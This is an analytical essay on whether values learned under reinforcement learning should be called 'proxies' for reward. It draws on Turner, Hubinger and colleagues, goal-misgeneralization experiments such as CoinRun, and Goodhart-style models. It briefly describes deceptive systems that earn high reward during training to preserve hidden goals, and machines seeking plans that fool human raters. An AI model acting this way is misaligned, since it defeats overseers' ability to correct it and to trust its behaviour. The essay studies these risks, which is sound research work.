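# Does calling learned values "proxies" assume that reward was the learner's goal?

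## Reward, learned values and the argument about bounded learners

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does. A learning algorithm uses the score, called the reward, to adjust the machine so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers train game-playing programs and robots this way, as well as language models that have already learned to predict text. The method does not settle what such a machine will pursue outside the conditions of its training. AI safety researchers commonly answer that it will pursue proxies, simpler things that stand in for some other goal. Researchers disagree about which goal that is, and some deny that it could be the reward.

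### Reward, policy and update

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner imagined a person who trains a machine by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Suppose the machine is an office robot, and the reward is a number sent to the training program, 1 for each button press and 0 for everything else.

The robot's policy is its learned mapping from situations to actions. It is a neural network that takes in a camera image and outputs a probability for each movement the robot could make. In a language model, the policy is the trained network, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes the same arrangement for a program that plays Pac-Man. An inner algorithm, the policy, takes in the pixels and outputs moves. An outer learning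 algorithm edits the inner one so that it tends to play better over time.

An update is one such edit. Suppose that a crushed cup lies beside the bin and that the policy gives a probability of 10 per cent to picking it up and dropping it in. On one trial the robot happens to do this, and the person presses the button. The learning algorithm works out which small changes to the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) would have made that movement more probable in response to that image, and makes them. Next time the probability may be 11 per cent. In the simplest version the change to the parameters θ is

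Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

where s is the situation, a is the action the robot took, πθ(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to that action, R is the reward that followed, and α is a small constant that sets the size of the step. The gradient term, ∇θ log πθ(a | s), gives the direction in which to move the parameters so that the action becomes more probable, and the reward scales how far they move. With R = 0 nothing changes. After thousands of trials the robot reliably picks up cups. It will also do something about cans, envelopes and dropped gloves, because the same parameters handle every image, and an edit made over a cup alters the response to whatever resembles one.

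### Intention, reward and learned value

The intended goal of the person with the button is a tidy office, with the rubbish in the bin and everyone's belongings left alone. The reward depends more narrowly on what the person notices falling into the bin and takes for rubbish. If a letter slides off a desk and the robot bins it, the person across the room may well press the button, and the resulting update makes the robot more likely to bin letters.

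A learned value is different again. It is a lasting influence that training has produced on the network's decisions, whether or not the network represents it as a goal. The robot might have acquired a tendency to bin rubbish, to bin anything light and crumpled, or to clear whichever stretch of floor the person usually watches. If the training office contained only cups and cans, all within the person's view, each of these tendencies would have earned the same reward.

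Much of the vocabulary for these distinctions comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the criterion by which training selects among systems the base objective. In reinforcement learning this is generally the expected return, the total reward a policy collects on average. Outer alignment is the problem of matching the base objective to the designers' intention, and inner alignment is the problem of matching the trained system's own objective to the base objective. They also distinguish what a system is "optimized to do" from what it "optimizes for". In their example, people designed bottle caps to keep water in bottles, but a cap does not search through possible outcomes for ones where the water stays in. A trained system has its own objective, in their sense, only if it runs such a search,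 using a criterion represented inside it. Learned values are a wider class, since a habit of grabbing crumpled things can steer a robot without any search.

### The argument

A bounded learner is a learner with limited computation, memory and experience, a description that fits every animal, person and machine there is. The argument that such learners end up with proxy goals has four premises:

1. The feedback that a learner receives matches the goal only imperfectly.
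2. A bounded learner cannot represent or compute the goal in full.
3. It therefore acquires simpler correlates of the goal, which earned good feedback during training.
4. In new conditions these correlates come apart from the goal.

So any bounded learner under imperfect feedback ends up with proxy goals.

Mismatches between feedback and goal are familiar from human administration. In 1902 French colonial officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats, so they paid a bounty for dead ones, and later for tails alone. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but live rats without tails began to appear around the city, and some people bred rats for the money. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) tell this story in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, and think that almost anyone who uses feedback to steer a complex system runs the same risk. Many goals cannot be observed directly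 (nobody could run a continuous rat census), no measure anticipates every future condition, and choosing consistently between options requires ranking them on a single scale, even when the goal involves many things. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) reach the same conclusion about machine learning, where developers have to turn aims such as satisfying human preferences into a formula. Premise 1 looks secure as long as "the goal" means what somebody intends. However, John and colleagues use "proxy" for the measure, here the rat tails, and not for anything that a learner comes to value.

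For the learner's own limits Maier and colleagues offer a piece of standard learning theory. They take aim at the belief that training produces a model which actually satisfies the objective it was trained on, and they divide the model's shortfall into parts:

L(f̂) − L(f*) = optimization error + estimation error + approximation error

L is the loss, a score for which lower is better, taken over all the cases the model will encounter in the world; f̂ is the model that training produces, and f* is the best possible function. Approximation error arises because a network of finite size cannot express every function. Estimation error arises because the training data are a finite and often skewed sample, and optimization error because the search for good parameters stops short of the best ones. None of the three can be negative, so the belief is true only if all of them are zero, and Maier and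 colleagues argue that in practice none is. *The sterile society*, a paper on evolutionary psychology, argues similarly that organisms rely on simpler indicators because pursuing a complex goal directly often takes too much computation and energy.

This is not enough to establish premise 3. A robot that fumbles one cup in fifty has a positive error but no rival goal. The argument's proponents must also explain why learners would fall short by acquiring a different goal, and they give two reasons.

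One reason is that simple mechanisms are easier for a training process to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A squirrel that hoards nuts by instinct needs far less brain than one that understands winter and plans for it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent, which makes many small edits to a network's parameters, to favour whatever most easily produces useful behaviour at the time. Networks have a known bias towards simple features. Maier and colleagues cite an image classifier that had learned to associate insects with the foliage behind them and could fail on insects photographed against other backgrounds.

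The other reason is that the training data is ambiguous. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even for a system with no shallow instincts, "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" would fit the data equally well. This ambiguity comes from the learner's limited experience, so a larger network would not remove it.

A toy case from Hubinger and colleagues shows how a correlate and a goal could separate later. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. Its reward function is

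O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise

and throughout training this agrees exactly with

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise.

In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might head for either. This thought experiment shows that seeking doors and seeking red objects can lead to different behavior, but not that they will. John and colleagues similarly argue that pressure on a measure does not guarantee that it will fail, because some measures have a direct causal tie to the goal and other pressures can keep the rest aligned with it. Premise 4 is therefore safest as a claim about some new conditions, with the risk presumably rising as those conditions become less like training. That claim is too weak to support the "any" in the conclusion.

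### Why the argument appeals to people on both sides of an older dispute

Researchers have long disagreed about which natural process AI training most resembles. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to human evolution, and human learning to in-context learning, in which a trained model learns from the text in front of it without any change to its parameters. Quintin Pope, interviewed on the AI safety podcast AXRP, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks people learn within their lifetimes mainly through error reduction and reward signals, much as a neural network does in training. The choice of comparison matters when forecasting an AI's values from human values. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolutionary examples freely, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book, they concede that there are large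 differences. Everything natural selection passed on had to fit into a genome of around 750 megabytes, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly.

The bounded-learner argument seems not to depend on whether we compare training a network to evolution or to a child's learning. Selection on genes works with limited information, a child has limited brain capacity and time, and a network has limited size and data. If the argument requires only imperfect feedback and limited capacity, it applies to all three, and rejecting the comparison with evolution does not weaken it.

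In *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, one contributor makes a similar argument in defense of evolutionary examples. The contributor writes that some things are true of learning algorithms in general, and that evolution is a good example of them, though others would serve. One such truth is that a model trained with a reward function R will not necessarily have an explicit goal of maximizing R, or even know what R is. This modest claim is compatible with a model that does maximize R, and it does not establish whether a model that doesn't has thereby acquired a proxy for R.

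### "The goal"

The argument depends on what "the goal" means in its first premise. In Hanoi, the goal was the officials' wish for fewer rats. Maier and colleagues also mean an intention, the developer's, when they discuss imperfect feedback. But they measure their three errors against the formal training objective, which in reinforcement learning is defined in terms of reward. Someone who takes premise 1 from the discussion of feedback and premise 2 from the discussion of the errors has changed the meaning of "the goal" between premises.

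The intended goal is even harder to identify in natural cases. For evolution, Yudkowsky and Soares treat passing on genes as the goal, but they put quotation marks round "wanted" and "training target" because natural selection has no wishes. For a single person learning over a lifetime, it is not obvious what the goal is. In a discussion of the essay *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe to ever generate human values*, one reader asked what defines the intended goal for an individual. The reply pointed to the reward signals that the person's own brain produces, so anyone who would refuse a life of having those signals directly stimulated counts as misaligned with them.

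Ordinary usage in the field encourages that reply. Maier and colleagues observe that people in machine learning commonly describe reinforcement learning as producing agents whose goal is to maximize reward, and that the subject's most influential textbook does so too. On that description, reward fills the blank in premise 1, and a robot that cares about trash in bins but is indifferent to the button has a proxy for button presses.

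Turner and others object that reward causes the updates that shape a learner, but that this does not make it a goal the learner was supposed to adopt. On their view, a robot that came to care about trash would care about trash itself, and calling that value a proxy for reward would misdescribe what the robot had learned.

The dispute raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether calling learned values "proxies" assumes that reward was the target, or whether the standard could be the designer's intention or something else. The second is whether it still follows, if reward was never the target, that a bounded learner under imperfect feedback will acquire values that its designers did not intend and that lead it astray in conditions unlike its training.

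## What makes one thing a proxy for another

A doctor who asks patients for their daily step count uses it as a proxy for health. A shoe company could use the same numbers as a proxy for wear on its soles. The numbers alone don't determine which, so "step count is a proxy" is incomplete, like "Lyon is north of". It can't be true or false until someone says what the count is a proxy for.

A complete proxy claim has the form "X is a proxy for Y, for some party or process, under conditions in which X and Y go together." Here X is the step count, Y is health and the party is the doctor. Y is the standard by which the doctor would judge whether the step count is a good guide. The conditions include patients walking the steps themselves, so they fail if someone clips the counter to a dog.

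People often use a proxy because they cannot observe what they care about in time. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but nobody has that information yet, as Braganza (2022) points out in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*. They rely instead on the opinions of a few reviewers.

The party has to appear in the claim because going together runs in both directions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that brings this out. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

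J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the total rewards that a policy collects on average under each function. In their example a person wants an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen cleaned, and values each room at 1. The robot's reward function mentions only the attic, so the rooms count for 1, 0 and 0. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1, and cleaning both of the other rooms scores 0, whereas the person values these results at 1 and 2. (If the reward function had mentioned the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal could occur.)

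Swapping J₁ and J₂ leaves the definition unchanged, so the definition doesn't determine which function is the proxy. The attic-only function is the proxy because the person cares about all three rooms. Skalse and colleagues call the person's own valuation the "true reward", but it is the person's preferences written as numbers, and a learning algorithm need not receive it. If we keep "reward" for the number that drives the updates, reward in this example is a proxy for the person's preferences.

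### A utility function with something left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who wants a robot to improve the world but cannot list everything she cares about. Her utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but the robot receives a proxy utility function that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all be high at once, and each has a minimum value. In one of their examples, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective.

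Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a state that maximizes the proxy score, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. To prove this, suppose some missing attribute were above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy score, so the original state could not have maximized it.

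Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works through a case with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below 0, and resources impose the limit

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best state divides resources equally. Then 2^x = 10, so x and y are both about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64. Now suppose that beauty is too hard to measure and that the proxy is x alone. The proxy is highest when y = 0. Since 2^0 = 1, this leaves 2^x = 19, which gives x ≈ 4.25 and a true utility of 4.25. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, one route to that state looks like this:

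| Happiness x | Beauty y | Resources used | True utility x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

At first, while there are spare resources, raising the proxy also raises true utility. Once they run out, getting more happiness means giving up beauty, and each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before. Giving up the last whole unit adds about 0.08 units of happiness.

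The starting point matters, however. From x = 2 and y = 2, true utility starts at 4 and ends at 4.25, so the person does slightly better by letting the robot maximize the proxy than by leaving the world alone. Neth uses this case against Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem. The theorem applies when, for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set, roughly one that does not extend forever in any direction. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. The example meets the condition, but its omitted attribute cannot fall below 0, which is not low enough to leave the person worse off from this starting point. Neth also objects that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower bound, although proxies can plainly do harm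 under such functions too.

He proposes a different test. Some omitted attribute must be above its floor at the start, and every attainable state with that attribute at its floor must be worse than the starting state. The example passes if it starts from 3 and 3, because the start is worth 6 and no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails if it starts from 2 and 2. This condition seems to me more useful for someone deciding whether to optimize a proxy, because it compares the result with what she already has. However, it concerns only where the process ends and does not identify the point at which optimization becomes harmful.

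Neth distinguishes subset proxies, which leave out an attribute, from proxies that keep all the attributes but simplify the formula, for instance by adding two values without weighting them by how much each matters. He also describes correlated proxies, which measure something of no value in itself because it tends to accompany something valuable. The office robot's taste for crumpled things would be a correlated proxy, because nobody values crumpledness. The basic model does not cover correlated proxies, but Neth shows that the theorem about floors extends to them.

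A proxy can also mislead by giving too much reward. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the true reward for reaching the final goal is a large number M. The proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at a stepping stone on the way to the goal, where it gives M/20. After reaching the goal, a machine must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again, but it can stay on the stepping stone and receive M/20 at every step. The policy with the highest average proxy reward therefore never leaves the stepping stone.

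In all these models, the standard is what a person values, and the proxy is the function given to the machine. The models also assume that the machine optimizes this function. They show what would follow if a trained system pursued its reward, but not whether training produces such a system.

### An objective that matches the training objective

Hubinger and colleagues instead define a proxy relative to the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is the expected total reward. They call a trained system proxy-aligned when it searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own that has correlated with the base objective during training.

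They give two examples with cleaning robots. The first robot aims to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. Sweeping cleans floors, so the robot scores well in training, but if it later gets the chance, it will scatter the dust and sweep again. The second robot aims to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner, and it cleans floors because that is where the dust is. When it finds a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil. The first robot cleans floors as a result of pursuing its proxy, whereas the second cleans them as a means to its proxy. A proxy and the training objective may also rise together because some third thing increases both.

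Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training may produce a proxy, even when the base objective itself would score at least as well, because a proxy saves computation. A robot with only the base objective would have to work out in each new room that sweeping leads to a better score. If training has already built in an interest in sweeping, the robot can spend its effort on planning how to sweep. This works only as long as the link between sweeping and the score is fairly stable, so the "under conditions" clause applies here too. By this argument, proxies are likely in complicated environments but not inevitable.

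"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes proxy alignment from approximate alignment, in which the system has a slightly inaccurate copy of the base objective because it can't represent the objective exactly. This matters for the bounded-learner argument because a limit on what a network can represent leads most directly to an inaccurate copy, which is not obviously a proxy for the original.

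Reward is the standard here, not the programmers' intention. A robot that cared about tidy offices for their own sake and ignored its score would count as proxy-aligned with respect to a reward for button presses if tidying offices and earning presses required different behaviour in some new situation. This would be true even if the robot did exactly what its owner wanted there.

### The coin at the end of the level

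A well-known example of a learned proxy in research on goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents could handle levels they had not seen before. The character starts at the far left, the coin is at the far right, and hitting any obstacle between them is fatal. The coin is the only source of reward.

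Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random accessible places, the agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

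An agent that runs right will sometimes reach a coin by accident, so the raw success rate can mislead. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the standard agent missed the coin, it kept going right.

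Langosco and colleagues also checked whether "go right" correctly described what their agent had learned. The coin had always been beside a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. They built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through, and all 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going. Their training method also used a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and helps compute the updates. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. In the same training run, the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall while the policy had learned to go right.

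When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents became much better at going to the coin. This suggests that the original agents could have learned to seek coins, but that their training levels gave them too little reason to.

If the standard is what the designers wanted, "go right" is a proxy for the coin, since in training going right always led there. It is equally a proxy for the reward, because only the coin gave reward. The experiment can't distinguish between these answers because the researchers moved the coin but never separated it from the reward. An agent that touched a moved coin would still have received 10. To separate them, researchers could take an agent that had learned to find moved coins and put it in levels where the coin gives no reward and a bare patch of ground gives 10. That would at least show whether the agent kept seeking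 coins after they stopped giving reward.

Both answers compare the agent's habit with something outside the agent. Whether the agent itself uses rightward movement in place of anything is a separate question. The doctor has health in mind, chose the step count because of it, and would drop the count after hearing about the dog. Langosco and colleagues found nothing similar in their agent, which ran past coins visible on the screen. In the agent's own decisions, "go right" seems to stand in for neither the coin nor the reward. But the training updates strengthened rightward movement because reward followed it. People who call the habit a proxy for reward may be referring to that history, which is compatible with the objection that reward was never the agent's goal.

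*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and received repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards.

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization does not require the agent to represent a goal. They count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, so several goals can fit the same behaviour. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, a system keeps the abilities needed for the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits a different one. When the researchers turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck, and they classed this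 as a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralization.

"Goal Misgeneralization" (Shah et al., 2022) includes an example that involves no reinforcement learning. Gopher, a large language model, received a prompt with ten worked exchanges in which the model evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model asked the user for their values before answering. When Gopher was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" The intended goal was to compute the answer with as few questions as possible, but Gopher behaved as though it had to ask at least one. Asking before answering is a proxy for the intended goal when the expression contains an unknown. The prompt taught the task without reward, so reward cannot be the standard for calling this behavior a proxy.

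Langosco and colleagues are less clear on this point. They define goal misgeneralization by low reward in the new environment, and they call the training reward the "intended objective". Treating the two as the same causes no problem in CoinRun, because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for exactly that. But when the office robot earns a button press for binning a letter, the reward and the intention already differ, and calling the reward the intended objective would hide the difference.

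### Proxies in regulated systems

John and colleagues, the source of the Hanoi rats story, use "proxy" most broadly. They describe any proxy failure with four terms: regulator, goal, agent and proxy. The regulator is the part of a system that pursues the goal by giving feedback, the agents receive the feedback, and the proxy is the output or property of the agents on which the feedback depends. In a school system, the government is the regulator, knowledge is its goal, teachers are the agents, and test scores are the proxy. The regulator need not be a person. For example, a mother's body may select among embryos using a chemical signal as a guide to the offspring's quality.

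In their account of the brain, the goal is the organism's utility or fitness, the proxy is a reward signal such as a burst of dopamine, and the agents are the preferences and habits that compete for reinforcement. This reverses the familiar picture in which learned values are the proxies. The preferences that reward shapes, which in a machine would be called learned values, are instead the things being regulated.

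The officials in Hanoi could have said what they wanted. A peahen choosing a mate probably doesn't think about the fitness of her chicks, and John and colleagues grant that she may only act as if she were trying to maximize it. They defend such talk as an efficient way to account for what biologists observe. That is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but it is a weaker basis for speaking of failure. If nobody holds the goal, whether a proxy has failed depends on which goal the observer assigned, and biologists disagree over whether cases such as runaway sexual selection are failures. The loss of the correlation between a showy tail and healthy offspring is a fact about peacocks, but calling it a failure requires someone to have chosen healthy offspring as the standard.

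John and colleagues add that regulation can pass through a cascade of proxies, each level serving the one above. A learned value can therefore be a proxy for reward while reward is itself a proxy for what the designer wants. The learned value may still be a bad proxy for the designer's goal, or not a proxy for it at all, because correlations can weaken at each link. Two errors can also cancel out. A robot rewarded for pressing buttons might come to care about tidy floors, which is further from its reward but closer to what its owner wants.

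The table shows what each use requires. Only proxy alignment clearly needs reward as the standard, though the more general term there is the training objective, which is a reward only in reinforcement learning.

| Use of "proxy" | What the proxy is | What it is a proxy for | Must the standard be reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified utility function (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell; Neth) | The objective written down for a machine or an institution | What a person values | No. Where there is a reward, it is the proxy. |
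| Proxy alignment (Hubinger and colleagues) | The objective that a trained system searches for ways to achieve | The base objective used in training | Yes, in reinforcement learning |
| Goal misgeneralization (Langosco and colleagues; Shah and colleagues) | A goal that fits the system's behaviour in new situations | The intended goal | No, though Langosco and colleagues treat the training reward and the intended goal as one |
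| Proxy failure (John and colleagues) | The signal on which a regulator bases its feedback | The regulator's goal, real or "as if" | No. The brain's reward signal is one of the proxies. |

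## The argument that reward shapes a learner and does not set its goal

Turner's objection to treating reward as the learner's goal, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, combines three claims that can be true or false separately:

- Reward is not by definition what a trained system pursues.
- A reward function is not the kind of thing that expresses a goal.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning will probably not care primarily about reward.

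A critic who uses these claims to object to the word "proxy" must also argue that if reward was never a goal for the learner to adopt, then learned values are not failed copies of it.

Turner's essay includes a test for whether a learner cares about reward. A "reward optimizer" reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. To pass, the office robot would have to choose a button press with trash still on the floor over a clean floor with no press. High scores are not enough, because a robot whose goal is clean floors also earns them. Since the test concerns only choices, a robot could pass it without representing reward explicitly.

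### What one update strengthens

The update given earlier was for a single action. When reward arrives only after many actions, the simplest algorithms of this family multiply by the total reward for the whole run. On average, the parameters then move in the direction

∇θ J(πθ) = E[ R(τ) · Σt ∇θ log πθ(at | st) ]

where τ is one run through the task, R(τ) is the total reward in that run, and E is the average over the runs that the current policy produces. J is the policy's expected total reward. This is the policy gradient. Reward appears on the right only as a multiplier. The gradient terms beside it depend on the policy and on what it did, and for a given run they would be the same whether R came from a person, a thermometer or a coin toss.

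A robot with only two parameters makes this easier to see. Its one decision is whether to grab, and it grabs with probability

p = σ(w · x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

where σ is the logistic function, x₁ measures how much trash the camera shows, and x₂ measures how much blue wall. In the training room a cup lies in front of a blue wall, and x = (1, 2), perhaps because the wall fills more of the picture. Both weights start at zero, so p = 0.5. The robot grabs the cup, and the person presses the button, which gives a reward of 1. For this policy the gradient of log p is (1 − p)x, so with a step size of 0.1 the weights change by

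Δw = 0.1 · 1 · (1 − 0.5) · (1, 2) = (0.05, 0.10).

The person pressed the button because of the trash, but the weight on the blue wall rose twice as much as the weight on the trash because the wall's feature was larger. How closely each feature was related to the reward made no difference. The reward only scaled the whole update, so a reward of 2 would have changed the weights by (0.10, 0.20).

| What the camera shows | Features x | Probability of grabbing before | Probability after |
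|---|---|---|---|
| Trash in front of a blue wall | (1, 2) | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Trash, no blue wall | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Blue wall, no trash | (0, 2) | 0.50 | 0.55 |

After one button press, the robot is more likely to grab at a bare blue wall than at trash in a white room. Further trials could reverse this, so a single update is not enough to predict a fully trained robot's habits.

The update also raised expected reward in the training room from 0.50 to 0.56, as expected from the equation for J. Training pushed the robot towards higher reward by strengthening whatever features were active when the robot acted. The calculation never compared the robot's weights with the rule the person follows when pressing the button.

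A third feature could measure how strongly the robot expects a button press, again with a starting weight of zero. If the feature is 0 in the training room, its weight stays at 0 however large the reward. If the feature is 3, its weight rises by 0.15, more than either of the other two weights. The update rule is the same in both cases, and it neither favours nor prevents an interest in button presses.

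Real networks complicate this because updates also change the features, so a network can come to represent something it did not represent at the start. *Reward is not the optimization target* originally described reward as strengthening the computations that came before it. In November 2022, Turner withdrew this as a general account of policy gradients. The corrected essay says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

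### Pursuit of reward is not part of the definition

Some readers of Turner's essay held that an agent which does not optimize reward is not a reinforcement learning agent. The word "agent" can be used this way if it covers the learning algorithm as well as the policy. But developers often deploy the policy alone, after updates have stopped, and the algorithm's definition does not determine what that policy aims at.

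The AI researcher Richard Ngo avoids the ambiguity by distinguishing the algorithm's optimization target from the policy's. In the trash example, the algorithm's target is reward, while the policy's might be clean floors, crumpled things or nothing in particular. Ngo disliked the essay's title because it implies there is only one target. He compared Turner to someone who notices that people do not aim at genetic fitness and then says biologists are wrong to describe evolution as optimizing for it.

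The same ambiguity may lie behind an exchange that Turner describes in a retrospective on the essay. He challenged Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, over a slide in a talk at an alignment workshop, and Bengio was incredulous that he disagreed. A reader suggested that Bengio had meant only that training searches for a policy with high reward. Turner didn't think so, because Bengio had seemed to claim that trained policies would keep maximizing reward in conditions unlike those in training.

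Evan Hubinger objected that the point was already known. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, of which he was the lead author, had explained in 2019 that nobody knew how to train a system that actually optimizes a specified reward function, and Hubinger thought most serious alignment researchers had since understood the distinction. Turner answered that experienced researchers still made the mistake when he asked them to predict the result of a particular training run. Hubinger and Turner agree that a trained system need not pursue its reward, but they disagree about how widely researchers understood this.

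Researchers have proved that, in some settings, certain algorithms converge on an optimal policy, which collects the most reward available. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state of the world and repeatedly updates each entry from the entries for neighbouring states. Turner imagines an enormous reward for taking drugs on the other side of the world. If the drugs are worth 100 and each step of distance multiplies the value by 0.9, a state ten steps away is worth about 35. Unless something nearer is worth more, the resulting policy is to travel to the drugs.

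The guarantee depends on the table covering every state, or on a learner trying every action often enough to fill in the table. Turner points out that a real-world robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so the theorems do not apply to it. This removes one reason to expect real systems to pursue reward, but they still might, since a learner can miss the optimal policy in many ways and still care about reward.

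*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a 2023 post, states the claim more narrowly, saying that running a policy trained with current methods "does not necessarily" produce a system that acts to maximize its reward function. According to the post, the researchers are the ones who target reward. In this form the claim is about mechanism, and it seems correct to me. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed *Reward is not the optimization target*, valued it mainly for this point, but later added that reward-seeking behaviour is fully compatible with the point and that he thought such behaviour very likely.

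### Whether a reward function can express a goal

Turner developed the claim about goals in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, whereas a reward, in the training he has in mind, is a number used to update a network. He therefore says that reward lacks the "type signature" of a goal. In programming, a type signature specifies the kinds of input a function takes and the kind of output it returns.

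Turner's main example is shaping, in which a trainer rewards steps on the way to a behaviour. Someone who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs might first give it a treat for lifting its front paws off the ground. The treat makes the dog more likely to lift them again, and the trainer can build on that. The trainer has no interest in lifted paws, so the treat would be false as a statement of what the trainer wants, but it works as a way of producing a dog that stands up. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. David Udell, whom Turner quotes, makes a similar point about parents, who can encourage things in a small child that they wouldn't want an adult to pursue with full ingenuity.

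One well-known plan is to solve outer alignment and then inner alignment, so that the machine pursues an objective that captures what people want. Turner argues in his second essay that both steps are harder than the problem requires. Suppose a developer wants a machine to make diamonds and trains it to care about how highly an expert would rate its plans. That machine has a reason to look for plans that fool the expert, while a machine that cares about diamonds does not, even if it was trained on the same expert's ratings. On Turner's view, the ratings need only produce the right values, and do not also have to hold up against a clever machine searching them for mistakes.

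Ngo made a similar point before Turner did. In a passage that *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* quotes, he calls the objective function developers' most powerful tool for shaping a system. He says it is powerful because particular samples affect the system's motivations, not because the function defines them. He concludes that developers should worry less about what would happen at the function's extreme optimum, which training never reaches.

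But Ngo also thought Turner took the point too far. Developers who reward a system for lying will probably get a less honest system, even if nobody can trace how the reward produced the dishonesty. Improving the reward is therefore still one of the best ways they have to improve what the system values. Turner accepted this common-sense claim but doubted more ambitious proposals, because he did not know how to tell whether a supposedly better reward function would produce better motives.

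Chris van Merwijk, one of Hubinger's co-authors, had a different objection. Their paper called the training criterion an "objective", but he said they had always understood that the criterion works by strengthening whatever computations led to reward. Their account of deceptive systems depends on this, because such a system gets high reward during training in order to keep its own goal, and the updates strengthen it anyway. Van Merwijk thought the two positions differed only in their use of the word "objective". Turner replied that the word misleads people when they reason about training, even if they would give the right answer when asked directly.

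The claim about types is too strong if it is about the function alone. In best-of-n sampling, a common technique, a developer has a language model generate, say, sixteen answers to a question, scores them all with a learned reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. The scores rank the options, and the system as a whole can fairly be said to optimize them. If the developer instead used the same reward model's scores to update the language model, the scores would act as multipliers. The function is the same in both cases, but it expresses a goal only when something uses it to choose among options.

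So Turner is right about what reward does in a policy-gradient update. Whether that is a reason to avoid the word "objective" is mostly a question of terminology, though the terminology matters in practice if it leads people to expect the wrong thing. Turner's second essay reports a comparison by Rohin Shah, who likens "training optimizes the network for reward" to Newtonian mechanics and the account in terms of successive gradients to quantum mechanics. The first description is easier to use and often good enough. It is least reliable for predicting what a network will do outside its training, which is what the argument about proxies concerns.

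In shaping, the trainer still has a goal, which is for the dog to stand on its hind legs. If the dog never gets beyond lifting its paws, it has fallen short of that goal, although it did exactly what earned the early treats.

### Whether trained systems will care about reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* supports the remaining claim, which is a prediction, with the example of someone who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning then strengthens some of the thoughts that led to eating the pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". Reward does not by itself create thoughts about reward. If the person was already thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning might strengthen that thought too, which Turner considers the most direct route to becoming a reward optimizer.

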